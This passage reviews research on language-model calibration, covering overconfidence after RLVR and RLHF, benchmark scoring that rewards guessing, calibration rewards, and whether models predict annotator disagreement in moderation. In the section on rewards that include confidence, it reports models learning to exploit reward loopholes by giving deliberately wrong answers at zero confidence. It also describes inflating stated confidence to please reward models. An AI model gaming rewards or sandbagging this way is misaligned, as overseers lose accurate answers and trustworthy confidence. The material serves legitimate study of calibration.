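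In both cases, training on hard labels calibrates the model to whatever the dataset recorded. The same fine-tuning on majority labels for offensiveness would probably look just as successful on the usual measure, as Kohli's hard-label model did.

Memorisation was also unlikely to do much harm in this experiment, because the model made only about one and a half passes through its 35,000 training examples (1,600 batches of 32). However, the tests used new questions from the same seven benchmarks, and Steyvers and colleagues found that training improves calibration much less on unfamiliar benchmarks.

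### What rewards and benchmarks favour

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used token probabilities to measure its confidence on a competition test before and after training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance between answers fell from 0.006 to 0.001. Theory predicts this sharpening when the reward depends only on the answer.

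As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, ECE did not get worse. Across five mathematics tests, it fell from 0.311 to 0.248 while accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. But a variant of ECE that covers only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, this variant could never be larger than ECE, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. A developer who tracks only ECE during such training could miss a rise in the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

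Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a different pressure, because the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. To test whether such reward models favour confident wording, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response and compared the rewards. Every reward model gave a higher reward to the high score, though by different amounts. They also found that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before it on five datasets, including arithmetic, science and common misconceptions.

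If a reward model scores "confidence: 9 out of 10" higher than "confidence: 4 out of 10" whether or not the answer is right, a language model can raise its reward by always writing 9. This would inflate its stated confidence even if the token probabilities of its answers stayed the same. The reward model's bias probably comes from the human preferences used to train it, since people may prefer answers that sound sure.

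Benchmarks can encourage false certainty too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

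Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Few benchmarks do anything similar. Among those discussed in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), only WildBench, which grades real user chats on a 10-point scale, gives partial credit for uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with minor falsehoods.

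The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Ordinary scoring gives a model no reason to decline a question, but it doesn't reward a stated confidence of 99% over one of 10%. A model can give its best guess, add that the guess is probably wrong, and lose no points. The bias in reward models and the sharpening effect of reinforcement learning explain overconfidence more directly.

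### Hard questions and easy ones

Most of these experiments used small open models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including several commercial ones, under an analysis plan registered in advance. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other six were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

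That gap of 9 points depended heavily on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they were right only 59% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems, so the exact figures for that set are uncertain.

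Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34% on average, but the actual probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, and the actual probability was 92%.

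Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty. From the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, the actual probability rose by 82 points and the stated confidence by 46. Confidence that rises only about half as much as the actual probability will tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Whether a model appears overconfident therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model.

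The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the chat models.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Developers train reasoning models largely with RLVR, so this result suggests that such training doesn't always ruin calibration. The task may explain why. A model that reasons at length can estimate a lifespan probability from what it has learned about mortality, and may have seen the life tables during training. It has no comparable way to calculate whether its solution to a mathematics problem contains a mistake. The reasoning models were also newer and probably larger than most of the chat models, so reasoning may not be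 the only cause.

### Rewards that include confidence

If a reward for correctness alone produces overconfidence, developers can ask the model to state its confidence and make the reward depend on that number too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both correct answers and accurate confidence. One that does is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence, the model earns

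correct answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is highest, at p², when its confidence c equals p. The model can therefore raise its average reward by making its confidence more accurate or by giving answers that are more likely to be right, since p² grows with p.

Changing the balance between the two parts can make deliberately wrong answers the better choice. Without the point for correctness, the highest possible average is −p(1 − p), so a model can earn the maximum of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. If the reward includes the point but doubles the penalty, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence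 is again better.

Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit these loopholes during training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on reading questions for which the researchers had removed some of the source texts.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
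| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions but by about a sixth on the easy ones, which fits the prediction that the model stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The balanced reward barely reduced accuracy here. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with it also stated confidence close to its actual accuracy, while the model rewarded only for correctness was badly overconfident.

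Ma and colleagues are less optimistic about combined rewards. They tested the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which uses the same balanced formula, on Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, ECE fell from 0.515 with ordinary RLVR to 0.224, but accuracy also fell, from 40.0% to 32.8%. That is a loss of about two problems, since the AIME has only 30. Over five mathematics tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points when both models also had to state their confidence.

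The researchers explain the loss with a proof that, in an overconfident model, a training step toward higher accuracy conflicts with one toward better calibration. The proof doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the behaviour that earns the most reward, not how training reaches it.

Ma and colleagues' own method uses separate rewards for correctness and confidence. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence. The correctness reward affects only the words of the answer, and the other reward affects only the confidence. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the same problem that were right. That share works like a soft label, but comes from the model's own attempts instead of annotators. Average accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. After ordinary RLVR, average accuracy was 57.4% and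 the ECE of stated confidence was 0.372. Using the same targets but merging the rewards gave an accuracy of 57.3% and an ECE of 0.258.

Changes to preference training have helped less so far. Huang and colleagues capped how far DPO can push a preferred answer above a rejected one, with a lower cap where the starting model was uncertain. The capped version gave 35% fewer wrong answers with near certainty than ordinary DPO after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one pass. The cap mainly prevented the damage from prolonged training and left most of the existing overconfidence in place.

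### Newer models and questions without a right answer

Little evidence has been published on the strongest commercial models. The GPT-4 technical report described how RLHF affected calibration, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not report this. Scale AI reports calibration error beside accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, although it ranks models by accuracy. In April 2025, Han's *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* reported that the two models had significantly lower calibration errors on that exam than their predecessors. Because of the hard-easy effect, such a difficult test will make most models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use.

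The technology site Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. This means that when GPT-5.5 did not get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer and seldom declined to answer. The result concerns guessing more than calibration, because a model can guess that often and still assign suitably low confidence to its guesses.

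None of these tests uses questions with contested answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to subjective tasks, and Tan and colleagues' theory assumes that every question has a definite set of correct answers. LifeEval comes closest, because the right confidence is a share of a population, as it is for a post that divides readers. But LifeEval can get that share from life tables, and no published table gives the share of readers who would find a particular post offensive.

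Developers could in principle use the balanced reward on such posts. But it would favour a stated confidence that matches readers' opinions only if each label came from one randomly chosen person rather than a vote.

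## Tests on contested questions: whether models know where people disagree

Researchers can compare a finished language model with a panel of annotators by asking the model how many annotators would call a post offensive, or by asking for its own verdict and measuring how certain it is. The two methods can give different results, just as a person can have a firm opinion about a post and still know that others disagree.

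### Asking models how people would divide

Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict disagreement in a study published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026. It covers hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers split the emotion data into three yes-or-no tasks, for a total of five datasets. From each, they took 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least a third of annotators had rejected the majority label.

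The researchers used five pairs of models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each pair had one model trained with RLHF and one reasoning model, which they class as a product of RLVR. The RLHF models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning. Some prompts included five examples with the share of annotators who said yes, and others had none. The prompt asked either for the percentage of annotators who would say yes or for a single label, which the researchers sampled ten times. These choices make 60 setups.

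Asking the models for a percentage brought them closer to the annotators than sampling did in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on random items and in 98% on contested ones. However, for sampling, the models had to name the label the annotators would most likely choose. A model that did this correctly would give the majority label every time, so it would look completely certain however divided the annotators were. Sampling might have worked better with a prompt to answer as one randomly chosen person.

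The table shows the results for the percentage question, averaged over the five datasets. The language models' results are also averaged over the five model sizes. The prompts contained no examples. The last two rows show small encoders that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on the annotators' shares for 1,250 to 2,000 items per dataset.

| Model | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, contested items |
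|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| RLHF, written reasoning | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| RLVR | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.288 | 0.195 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.346 | 0.184 | 0.175 |

Written reasoning brought the RLHF models closer to the annotators on contested items in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the RLVR models to reason longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

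The study's main conclusion is that RLVR makes models worse at predicting disagreement. On contested items, the RLVR models won 18% of their comparisons with RLHF models. The paper's detailed results reproduce that figure if an RLVR model has to beat both versions of its RLHF counterpart, the one that answers directly and the one that reasons first. Three equally good methods would each win about 33% of such comparisons, so the deficit is smaller than it would be in a two-way comparison, where equally good methods would each win 50%.

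Four of the five RLVR models were not themselves trained with RLVR. They are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of its reasoning model R1. These four won 4 of their 40 comparisons on contested items. R1 itself won 5 of 10 against its partner, DeepSeek-V3, though some margins were tiny. The study's only direct test of RLVR therefore shows no clear harm.

The choice of contested items also favoured cautious models, because between 50% and 67% of annotators chose the majority label on every one. A model that always answered "50%" would have an average distance of at most 0.167, lower than any language model's average in the table. On the random items, where constant caution gives no advantage, the RLVR models had the smallest distance in 62% of comparisons and the highest variance correlation in 40%. The RLVR models seem to give more extreme estimates, but they are no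 worse at identifying which items divide people.

None of the language models predicted disagreement well. A correlation of 0.24 means the models' estimates explain about 6% of the variation in annotators' disagreement, although small panels make such correlations look weaker than they are. Increasing model size helped less on contested items. Performance rose with size in 87% of settings for predicting the majority label, but in only 57% for distance on contested items.

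The fine-tuned encoders did better on average, even though they are far smaller. They had an advantage because they were trained on labels from the same pool of annotators that supplied the test labels. Despite this advantage, they failed to identify the divisive items in chatbot preferences, where their variance correlations were 0.003 and 0.020, while the language models averaged between 0.14 and 0.18.

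Ni and colleagues read R1's and V3's reasoning on 40 items to explain why RLVR models did worse on contested items. In 85% of these, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way. V3's reasoning gave more weight to readers' different backgrounds. For example, one post mocked "the left" for its reaction to a judge's retirement. R1 wrote that the left is not a protected group, whereas V3 wrote that people on the left might find such language offensive.

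The researchers suggest that this habit comes from training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They chose the items on which the two models' predictions differed most, so the sample exaggerates the contrast. The sample also came from the only pair of models in which the RLVR model did not clearly perform worse.

### Calibration and predicting disagreement

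Reasoning models can be well calibrated and still predict poorly how people disagree. Yoon and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning helps models judge how likely their own answers are to be right, which seems to contradict the study of annotator disagreement. Ni and colleagues reply that calibration and predicting disagreement are "orthogonal abilities". They note that a model can have no calibration error when measured against the majority-vote label and still fail to predict that 40% of annotators chose the other label.

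To forecast its own success, a model needs information about its weaknesses, such as which slang it interprets poorly, whereas predicting a split requires information about the readers. A model could have strong evidence that a post divides readers almost evenly but none about which side is slightly larger. It should then report a split near 50% with high confidence, and also a 50% chance that it has the majority label wrong.

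"Orthogonal" is too strong if each label comes from one randomly chosen person, because a model that predicts the true share of opinion on every post is then also calibrated. But a calibrated model may not predict those shares, as with the hypothetical model A, which gave every post the same confidence. Good calibration on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict where readers disagree, and training that improves calibration may not improve those predictions.

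### How certain the models' own verdicts are

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) was an early comparison of language models with panels of annotators. It used pairs of sentences and estimated the models' answer distributions from token probabilities and repeated samples. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to offensive language, using 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five trained annotators, and twelve models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5.

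They asked each model at five temperature settings, from 0 to 1, whether a tweet was offensive. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. They treated the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence and measured its squared distance from the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the best of the models they measured this way. The last two rows are calculations for comparison. One assumes that GPT-4o had the same accuracy but gave the same verdict at every temperature, and the other assumes a constant confidence of 50%.

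| | All five agree | Four of five agree | Three of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Squared error | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| Squared error if every verdict were certain | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.240 |
| Squared error if every answer were 50% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

On the most contested tweets, GPT-4o's error was much closer to that of a model that is always fully confident than to that of one that always answers 50%. Across the models, repeated answers to these tweets remained consistent, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly direct evidence that the models are overconfident about contested posts, although five answers per tweet measure confidence only coarsely.

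The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a fault in the models. A three-to-two vote is a poor guide to what most readers think, so even a model that always gave the answer most readers would give might score only about 66% on these tweets, not far above GPT-4o's 60%. The models did lean toward calling doubtful tweets offensive, though. When three of five annotators had called a tweet inoffensive, the models agreed with them only 46% of the time.

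Adding labeled examples to the prompt made GPT-4o slightly more accurate overall but raised its squared error on the most contested tweets from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. Lu, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on hard labels. Its error on the most contested tweets rose slightly, from 0.229 to 0.237, after training on 1,800 unanimous tweets, but fell to 0.167 after training on 1,800 tweets with three-to-two votes.

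Both cases used hard labels, so the difference came from the choice of tweets. Similar tweets with three-to-two votes often get opposite labels, which makes a model trained on them less certain, as the theory of averaging predicts. A developer who removes contested items to get "clean" training data would lose this benefit.

### Emotions and mistaken uncertainty

A model can also differ from annotators without being overconfident. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) compared four models with annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labeled each comment using 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each model. They measured the gap between the models' and annotators' labels with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions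 with no overlap.

| Model | Divergence from annotators | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on these data | 0.299 | 0.471 |

All four language models were only slightly more uncertain where people disagreed more. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did much better, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The 2,000 comments came from the full collection, which includes RoBERTa's training data, so it may have been trained on many of them. Panels of three to five people choosing among 28 labels also give a noisy measure of disagreement.

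Much of the mismatch came from which emotions the models assigned to a comment, rather than from excessive certainty. Temperature scaling, which flattens the models' probabilities, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from 0.558 to 0.546. Correcting how often it used each emotion lowered it to 0.505. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and Llama all chose "disapproval" and "annoyance" too often and "neutral" too rarely.

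Models agreed most with people on emotions with obvious verbal signs. The correlation between a model's rate of choosing a label and the annotators' rate was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but 0.05 to 0.18 for realization, which usually has to be inferred from context.

### When several labels apply at once

Many comments express more than one emotion. A language model normally labels these by listing the emotions one at a time. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined the probabilities behind each label in the list. They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in pretrained and tuned versions. At each step, the models tended to put nearly all the probability on one label, leaving little even for the labels they wrote next. This tendency was stronger in the larger models and in the tuned ones. On a set of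 tweets, the highest probability was typically around 40% for the smaller pretrained model and often close to 100% for the larger tuned ones.

The second-ranked label was also a poor predictor of the label the model listed next. On the tweets, the model continued its list with a different label in 48% to 69% of cases.

These probabilities mostly reflect which label the model will write next, and they are easy to misread as confidence that a label applies. The softmax makes the probabilities at each step sum to 100%, although anger and disgust can both apply to the same text. A model that goes on to write "anger, disgust" can give "anger" 99% at the first step, which leaves at most 1% for "disgust". Reading the 99% as the share of people who see only anger makes the model look more certain than it is, partly because of the format.

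The models may contain more information about human judgment than appears in their answers. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues measured the distance between a model's output and the annotators' shares, summed over seven groups of emotions. The distance was 1.31 for the list that the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote. It was 0.71 for a simple classifier that used the model's internal state instead, close to the 0.63 of a fine-tuned BERT encoder. Some of the classifier's success came from the human labels it was trained on, but it could only use information already in the model's internal state.

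### Majority labels as examples in a prompt

Users often put labeled examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model, and these examples usually carry aggregated labels. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) studied how such labels affect models' judgments of emotion and morality. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, prompts with 45 examples. The texts and their order stayed the same, but the labels came either from one annotator or from the aggregate. They also used prompts in which the labels had no relation to the texts, to find out what a model would answer from its existing knowledge.

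The models predicted the aggregated labels worse than they predicted most individual annotators' labels. On average, the aggregate ranked at the 22nd percentile for final performance and at the 39th for improvement over the prompts with unrelated labels. The researchers conclude that models treat aggregated examples largely as noise and fall back on their priors.

They explain that different annotators are in the majority on different texts, so the aggregated labels don't follow any one person's rule. An individual can be more consistent. One annotator tended to choose the label "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure, and examples from this person improved the models' predictions of that label in 11 of 12 tests.

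The study by Chochlakis and colleagues suggests a kind of narrowing in which a model keeps its existing view despite evidence that should have changed it. It doesn't show that aggregated examples make a model more confident, because they recorded only one deterministic answer per prompt and no probabilities. The evidence is also limited, since each group of annotators had only 71 to 100 test items and few of the correlations were statistically significant. Aggregation can't be the whole problem, because a smaller BERT-based system learned the aggregated labels much better than any of the language models did.

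### Tests of 2026 models

Only a few studies on contested questions include models released in 2026, and none of those discussed here covers the most capable models of late 2026. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested the widest selection in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, classified the same texts themselves using the same written rules.

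The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the students. On those texts, the average disagreement was equivalent to about two of the 13 models dissenting, compared with about half a model where the students were unanimous. Most models also changed their answers more readily on the texts that divided the students when the researchers altered the prompt slightly.

Even when one model keeps giving the same verdict, disagreement among different models can reveal that a text is hard to classify. This partly offsets the other results. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports this idea with 825 statements that experts had labeled. The more GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed about a statement, the less accurate their majority vote was. Models from different companies varied much more than models from the same company, and telling a model to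 imitate particular experts added little variation.

Disagreement between models is still an imperfect substitute for disagreement between people. Two dissenters among 13 models is a lopsided vote for texts that split a panel of three people. Part of the disagreement on the political science tasks also came from unclear wording in their written rules, whereas clearer rules would not settle what people personally find offensive. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

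Bazaid and Zubiaga tested models on sexism in Arabic comments, where judgments depend more on values. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted majority labels about as well as a fine-tuned Arabic encoder, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.77. But the encoder missed implicit sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra systematically labeled too many comments about gender as sexist, including religious advice on modesty, even when the prompt contained the annotators' definition. Both kinds of model made more errors on contested comments.

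### Why these tests can't identify the cause

Comparing finished models with annotators can show that the models' probabilities don't match human opinion, but it can't show that hard labels caused the mismatch. By the time researchers test a model, it has gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and usually several rounds of reinforcement learning. Developers seldom publish the labels they used, so outsiders can't tell how many came from a vote.

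Other causes could produce much of the same evidence. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on fewer answers even when the reward reflects a divided public. A model may have too little information about the people on a panel, or a researcher may ask it for the majority label when they want the whole distribution. A lean toward "offensive" or "disapproval" could come from safety training or from the pretraining text, and soft labels would not necessarily remove it.

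Comparisons between related models do little to narrow the possible explanations. The tuned Llama models had sharper probabilities than the pretrained ones, but tuning changed their training data, objective and answer format at once. R1 and V3 also differ in more than the type of reward. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to take the controlled experiments already done on small classifiers and encoders and repeat them with a pretrained language model of this size. The transfer tests of DPUA by Lu, Ji and colleagues used larger models than those experiments, but changed more than the labels.

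## Studies of decisions: what false certainty does to moderation, annotation and advice

A model's false certainty does harm when somebody acts on it. In content moderation, for example, a platform may use a model's confidence to separate clear cases, which the model handles, from doubtful ones, which go to people.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts. Readers all agree about 700 of them and split 60–40 on the other 300. The platform accepts the model's label when its confidence is at least 90%, and a human moderator decides the rest. If the model's confidence matches the share of readers who agree with its label, it gives 60% on the contested posts, so all 300 go to the moderator. A model that is 98% confident on every post sends none to the moderator. Even if it always picks the majority label, a randomly chosen reader would reject that label on 120 of the 300 contested posts, on average.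 An operator who trusted the 98% figure would expect only 6 rejections among those 300.

The figure of 300 is invented, but low agreement is common in real data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 for HateXplain and 0.27 for a large collection of Reddit comments labeled by emotion.

Changing the threshold doesn't help with the model that gives 98% to every post, because any threshold refers either all the posts or none. If its confidence were too high everywhere but still lower on the contested posts, the operator could raise the threshold to refer those.

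Referring a post to a person doesn't automatically make the decision more acceptable, either. If the moderator judges contested posts as a randomly chosen annotator would, the chance that a second such person disagrees is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

That is 144 rejections on the 300 posts, compared with 120 for a model that always picks the majority label. Referring a post to a moderator is worthwhile if the moderator has something the model lacks, such as the surrounding conversation, a better grasp of the platform's policy, colleagues to consult, or the option of a warning label instead of removal.

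### Letting a model abstain

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. A classifier proposes a label, and a separate rule determines whether the system uses it or abstains. Coverage is the share of items the system labels. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, raises accuracy on the remaining items. In the moderation example, the model that is always 98% confident has 100% coverage, and a random annotator agrees with 88% of its labels. The model that matches readers' opinions has 70% coverage, and annotators agree with all the labels it gives.

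In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, an early test of selective prediction on subjective tasks, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-large on majority labels and added a second component that estimates how a crowd would divide over each item. The system abstains when the classifier's probabilities are far from the estimated crowd's. If the classifier gives "hateful" 98% and the estimated crowd gives it 60%, the total variation distance is 0.38, and the system would abstain at any cutoff below that. If both give 60%, the distance is 0 even though the item is contested, so the better versions are also more likely to abstain when the classifier's own entropy is high.

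For sentence pairs, the researchers trained the crowd estimator on the 100 labels per item in ChaosNLI. No hate-speech dataset had that many labels per post, so they modeled 24 individual annotators who had each labeled more than 2,000 posts in other collections, and combined the predictions. The table compares Crowd-Calibrator with an ordinary confidence threshold on the same classifier.

| Test data | Measure | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
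|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Coverage at 80% accuracy | 62% | 76% |
| ChaosNLI | Coverage at 90% accuracy | 8% | 36% |
| Hate speech, same sources as training | Coverage at 90% accuracy | 69% | 70% |
| Hate speech, same sources as training | Coverage at 95% accuracy | 48% | 46% |
| Hate speech, Davidson dataset | AUROC | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Hate speech, Founta dataset | AUROC | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck dataset | AUROC | 0.556 | 0.825 |

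On ChaosNLI, coverage at 90% accuracy rose from about 26 pairs to 111, which is a large gain but on a test set of only 312 pairs. On familiar hate speech the method made almost no difference. Its advantage on the three unfamiliar datasets is harder to interpret, because the crowd estimator was trained on hate-speech collections that the classifier was not. The researchers also report whichever group of annotators gave the best results on each dataset. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra training data and favourable selection rather than from information about disagreement.

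All these scores count an answer as right when it matches the recorded label, so they don't directly measure whether Crowd-Calibrator abstained on posts that people disagree about. One example suggests that it sometimes did. It abstained on the post "Men r trash tho right", which the classifier labeled not hateful although the recorded label was hateful.

Soft labels alone did not help with abstention in this study. A RoBERTa trained on them covered only 32% of the familiar hate speech at 95% accuracy, compared with 48% for the version trained on majority labels. The way the researchers built the soft labels may be partly responsible. Because most posts had few annotations, the researchers passed the vote counts through a softmax instead of using each label's share of the votes. A two-to-one vote and a single vote then produce the same target, with 73% on the leading label.

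Later work uses language models to estimate disagreement without a trained crowd estimator. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) ran five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano on each of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset. They prompted each copy to focus on either harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy gave a verdict and a written justification. The researchers counted the verdicts as agreeing when at least four matched, and they measured how similar the justifications were. They measured human disagreement by the normalised spread of the annotators' ratings.

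| Verdicts | Justifications | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |

The task was to find the quarter of posts on which annotators disagreed most. A single copy's stated confidence was the weakest signal, with an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among ten repeated answers reached 0.64, and the method based on verdicts and justifications reached 0.72. When the researchers gave all five copies the same prompt, the method no longer did better than measuring how much the justifications differed. The useful information came from asking for different points of view, which fits the earlier finding that models contain more information about disagreement than their verdicts show.

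The table also shows that the verdicts split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that referred every split would send about three quarters of its posts to people. Wawer and Chudziak consider posts with matching verdicts and similar justifications to be candidates for automatic decisions, yet annotators disagreed more about those posts than about posts with matching verdicts and different justifications. With only 41 posts in the group, that difference could be due to chance. The study did not test the system with working moderators, so it doesn't establish that referral by this method leads to better decisions.

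Another approach has the model return a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right label with a chosen frequency, and *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) applies it to disagreement in content moderation. For a post that divides readers, a moderator might see both "offensive" and "not offensive" instead of one label with a misleading 98% confidence score.

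### Models in place of annotators and judges

Researchers and companies also use language models for labeling that people used to do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes proposals to do this even for hate speech and political affiliation, and warns that models tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do. High agreement is usually taken as a sign of good annotation, so a model-labeled dataset can look better than the human-labeled one it replaces even when it has lost the disagreement among human annotators.

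The loss is easy to calculate for a post on which people split 60–40. Five randomly chosen people are unanimous about 9% of the time. Five answers from a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 98% are unanimous

0.98⁵ = 0.90

or 90% of the time. Collecting several answers per post therefore doesn't restore the disagreement, and soft labels built from those answers are nearly as extreme as majority labels. A second model trained on them would learn the first one's certainty, and nobody could correct it later from the dataset, because the dataset holds no human votes.

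A similar distortion arises when a model acts as a judge, choosing the better of two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer chatbot A's response to chatbot B's in every comparison. Human votes would give A a win rate of 60%. A judge that always picks the response most people prefer would correctly rank A first, but would give it a win rate of 100%, greatly exaggerating its lead.

### Whose views disappear

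A majority label can leave out the judgments of the people a post targets, because they are often too few to win a vote. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that these people are especially well placed to judge whether the post is harmful, because they bear the harm and are likely to know more about it.

For instance, suppose a targeted group makes up 10% of the annotator pool. Every member finds a post offensive, and so do 30% of everyone else. The overall share is

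0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

so the majority label is "not offensive". A random panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody from the group. Better calibration would not solve this problem, because a model that gives "not offensive" exactly 63% describes the pool correctly and still gives no hint that the people targeted are unanimous.

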